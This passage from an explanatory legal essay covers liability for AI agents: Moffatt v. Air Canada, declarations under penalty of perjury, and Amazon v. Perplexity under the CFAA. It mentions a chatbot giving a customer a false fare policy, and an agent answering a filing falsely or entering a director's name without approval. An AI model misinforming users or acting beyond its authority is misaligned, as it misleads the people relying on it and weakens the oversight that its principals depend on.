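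In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a reduced fare after buying a ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow this after travel. Air Canada suggested in its defence that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

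*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that rests on negligent misrepresentation, not contract, and doesn't bind other courts. It therefore doesn't prove that companies are bound by what their AI does, though lawyers often cite it for that. In the example filing, an insurer that relied on the false declaration could still argue, as Moffatt did, that the firm had carelessly misinformed it. "The agent wrote it" would be a poor defence, but the insurer would also have to show that the firm owed it a duty of care.

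Treating an agent as a tool can leave its user with less protection than an employer has. If an employee buys something without authority, the employer can sometimes refuse to pay, unless the seller reasonably believed that the employee had authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of this area of law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. On that view, a program has no legal authority, so its user may be unable to refuse payment by arguing that the program exceeded it.

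Users can recover some of that protection by telling sellers the agent's limits. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends protocols that communicate those limits. For example, if the firm's signed AP2 mandate sets a maximum price of $200 and the supplier accepts an order for $900, the supplier can hardly claim it didn't know the limit.

### A declaration needs a person

Contract law can bind a firm to terms that no person has read, but a statement under penalty of perjury is valuable only if a particular person has vouched for it.

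US federal law often lets people use a written declaration instead of a sworn statement. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1746, the person making it must sign and date it, and state under penalty of perjury that it is true and correct. An agent can draft the text, but the declaration has to be that person's own. The federal perjury statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1621, punishes anyone who wilfully signs a material statement as true without believing it.

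Some declarations must also rest on the signer's personal knowledge. Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires this of any declaration that supports or opposes a request for judgment without a trial, and the declaration must show that the signer is competent to testify about the matter. Courts often let a company officer gain personal knowledge by reviewing company records.

By that standard, the director would have to read the inspection report but wouldn't have to inspect the machine. If only the agent had read the report, the director would have weaker knowledge, based on what the agent said about it. The standard is often lower for filings outside court, which may require only a statement that is true "to the best of my knowledge and belief".

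The registry in the example is invented, so its rules can be too. Suppose its form includes a declaration under penalty of perjury in the director's name, and the answer about open faults is false:

| What happened | Is the filing the firm's act? | Has the director made the declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| The director read the answers, knew about the guard and signed | Yes | Yes, and it may be perjury |
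| The director signed without reading | Yes | Yes, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove wilful lying |
| The agent entered the director's name under a general permission to file | Probably | Probably not |

Signing without reading is still risky. California's penal code, for example, treats an unqualified statement that a person doesn't know to be true as if the person knew it to be false. A director who never looked at the answers could therefore be in more trouble there than under the federal statute.

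In the last row, the public register contains a declaration in the director's name that no person has made. The firm may still owe money to people who relied on it, or face a fine if the filing rules don't require intent. But the threat of prosecution is supposed to make the director check the answers, and it has lost most of its effect because the director can truthfully deny making the statement and nobody can prosecute the agent.

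UETA doesn't fill this gap. Section 9 can connect the electronic record to the firm, but it can't supply knowledge the director lacked. The UNCITRAL Model Law doesn't apply because it covers only actions connected with contracts.

In the US, a tax preparer can complete a return and send it electronically, but the taxpayer must first sign Form 8879, declaring under penalties of perjury that they have examined a copy of the return. The registry could use its phone app to get a similar declaration from the director. UETA and E-SIGN both allow electronic signatures on statements made under oath, so if the app showed the director the full wording, the approval could itself be the declaration. The director would then be making a filing that the agent had prepared.

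### Amazon v. Perplexity

A site's owner may also want to block an agent that a user has chosen to use. Amazon tried to do this under anti-hacking laws in a dispute with Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a customer's Amazon account.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to identify the Comet Assistant with a user-agent string. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

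On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if the customers had given theirs. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported one such suspension, by two judges of the Ninth Circuit appeals court, on 17 March.

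At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, and said the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI, according to a report on Stockopedia.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The decision depended on how the Assistant works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out in detail:

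1. The user tells the Assistant what to find or buy.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The browser on the user's computer carries them out and exchanges data with Amazon.

On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user accessed Amazon's computers with its help. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly but still applies only to a person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

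The judges distinguished an earlier case that Amazon relied on, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. They were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak because much of it concerned the risk that the Assistant would not choose the best product or price.

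The digital rights group EFF, which had supported Perplexity's position in court, considers the decision right because users operate the tool. That argument is strong for software on a user's own computer but weaker for AI agents in general, because Perplexity's servers determined where the browser should click.

### What the ruling leaves open

The Ninth Circuit judged only how likely Amazon was to win, based on the facts presented so far. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose provider communicates directly with the site. The judges also declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including tort law (civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass).

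Cooley's second condition could affect many agents. Requests from OpenAI's cloud browser, for example, don't come from the user's computer. A court might still decide that the user was the one accessing the site, but it couldn't simply follow the reasoning about Comet.

The ruling gives the clearest protection to agents that run in a user's own browser, which are also the hardest for sites to recognise. A provider that runs its agent on its own servers and signs every request is easier to identify, and may also be easier to sue. The ruling therefore gives providers a legal reason to choose a design that makes their agents harder to identify, although it doesn't reward concealment itself.

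Amazon asked the court to reconsider. It argued that the decision weakened site owners' ability to set terms for AI agents and exposed them to agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences", according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The case went back to the district court.

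On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how its own servers worked. The ruling depended on what those servers do, so the accusation could be important if Amazon can support it.

### How a site can still refuse an agent

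The Ninth Circuit added in a footnote that Amazon can still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users". A site can also block any agent it recognises without going to court. Amazon, for example, began blocking Meta's Muse agent on 20 September. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent's continued access violated the terms those customers had agreed to.

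Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. The signatures that DataDome noticed on some of Muse's requests began about three weeks after the block. The timing suggests that blocking an agent may pressure its provider to identify it, but Meta could have planned the change earlier.

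Amazon argues that shopping agents should respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. The comparison supports Amazon's position that agents should identify themselves, since a restaurant knows which app sent an order. It fits less well when a customer uses software in their own browser, because a restaurant doesn't normally choose which phone its customers order with.

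A practical weakness of terms of service is that they bind the people who agreed to them, who are usually customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He worries that people could break the law by accident if every site's terms restricted their tools, but he also sees why the law might support a site that has clearly refused agents.

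IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* suggests that users may be the more legally appropriate target, because someone who directs an agent is generally responsible for its conduct. Amazon initially suspended some customers' accounts, then reversed course. Few shops will want to sue their customers, so blocking and suspension will probably matter more than lawsuits. An agent could also tick "I agree" on terms that prohibit agents, and under section 14 that click might well bind its user to those terms.

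A public registry has less freedom than a shop to ban agents, because the law requires every firm to file there. The registry probably needs a legal basis for refusing a filing that meets the rules. It can use its terms more helpfully, for example by requiring the director to approve a draft in the app before it becomes the firm's declaration. This resembles the agreed procedure in article 7 of the Model Law, and it would avoid disputes between the registry and the firm about whether the agent's submission was the firm's act.

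### Is existing law enough?

Those who think existing law is sufficient can point out that someone chose the agent, gave it a task and expected to benefit. If that person could avoid a contract whenever the agent did something surprising, sellers would bear the risk of software they had never seen, and users would have little reason to choose careful agents. Article 10 of UNCITRAL's Model Law applies the same principle to legal duties, so using an automated system is not in itself an excuse for breaking a rule.

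UETA's 1999 comments assume that electronic agents follow preset programming, but mention that autonomous ones might appear during the Act's lifetime and that courts could interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

The opposing argument is that pointing to whoever deployed the agent identifies a responsible person but does not establish what that person knew or intended. In the example filing, a model answered a question about the guard that neither the director nor the provider had considered. This difficulty did not arise in *Quoine* because a programmer had chosen the price. In the Shambaugh case, where the operator denied any part in the post, an American defamation claim would normally require some fault by the operator, such as carelessness in setting up or supervising the agent.

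For ordinary contracts, the first argument is stronger. When an agent makes a mistake in a deal between an honest buyer and an honest seller, one of them has to bear the loss, and the buyer was better able to set a spending limit. An exception like article 8 for orders that the seller should have questioned would deal with most of the unfair results. The second argument is stronger for perjury, defamation and other areas where liability depends on a person's state of mind.

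Existing law also leaves users and providers to divide much of the responsibility by contract, and the provider usually writes the contract. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that providers use disclaimers to pass responsibility for transactions to users, and that a court might refuse to enforce a disclaimer that passes on all of it. If the insurer recovers its loss from the firm, the firm may try to recover it from the agent provider. The firm would then have to show that the provider's product was at fault, and that the director could not have been expected to catch the error by reading five answers on a phone.
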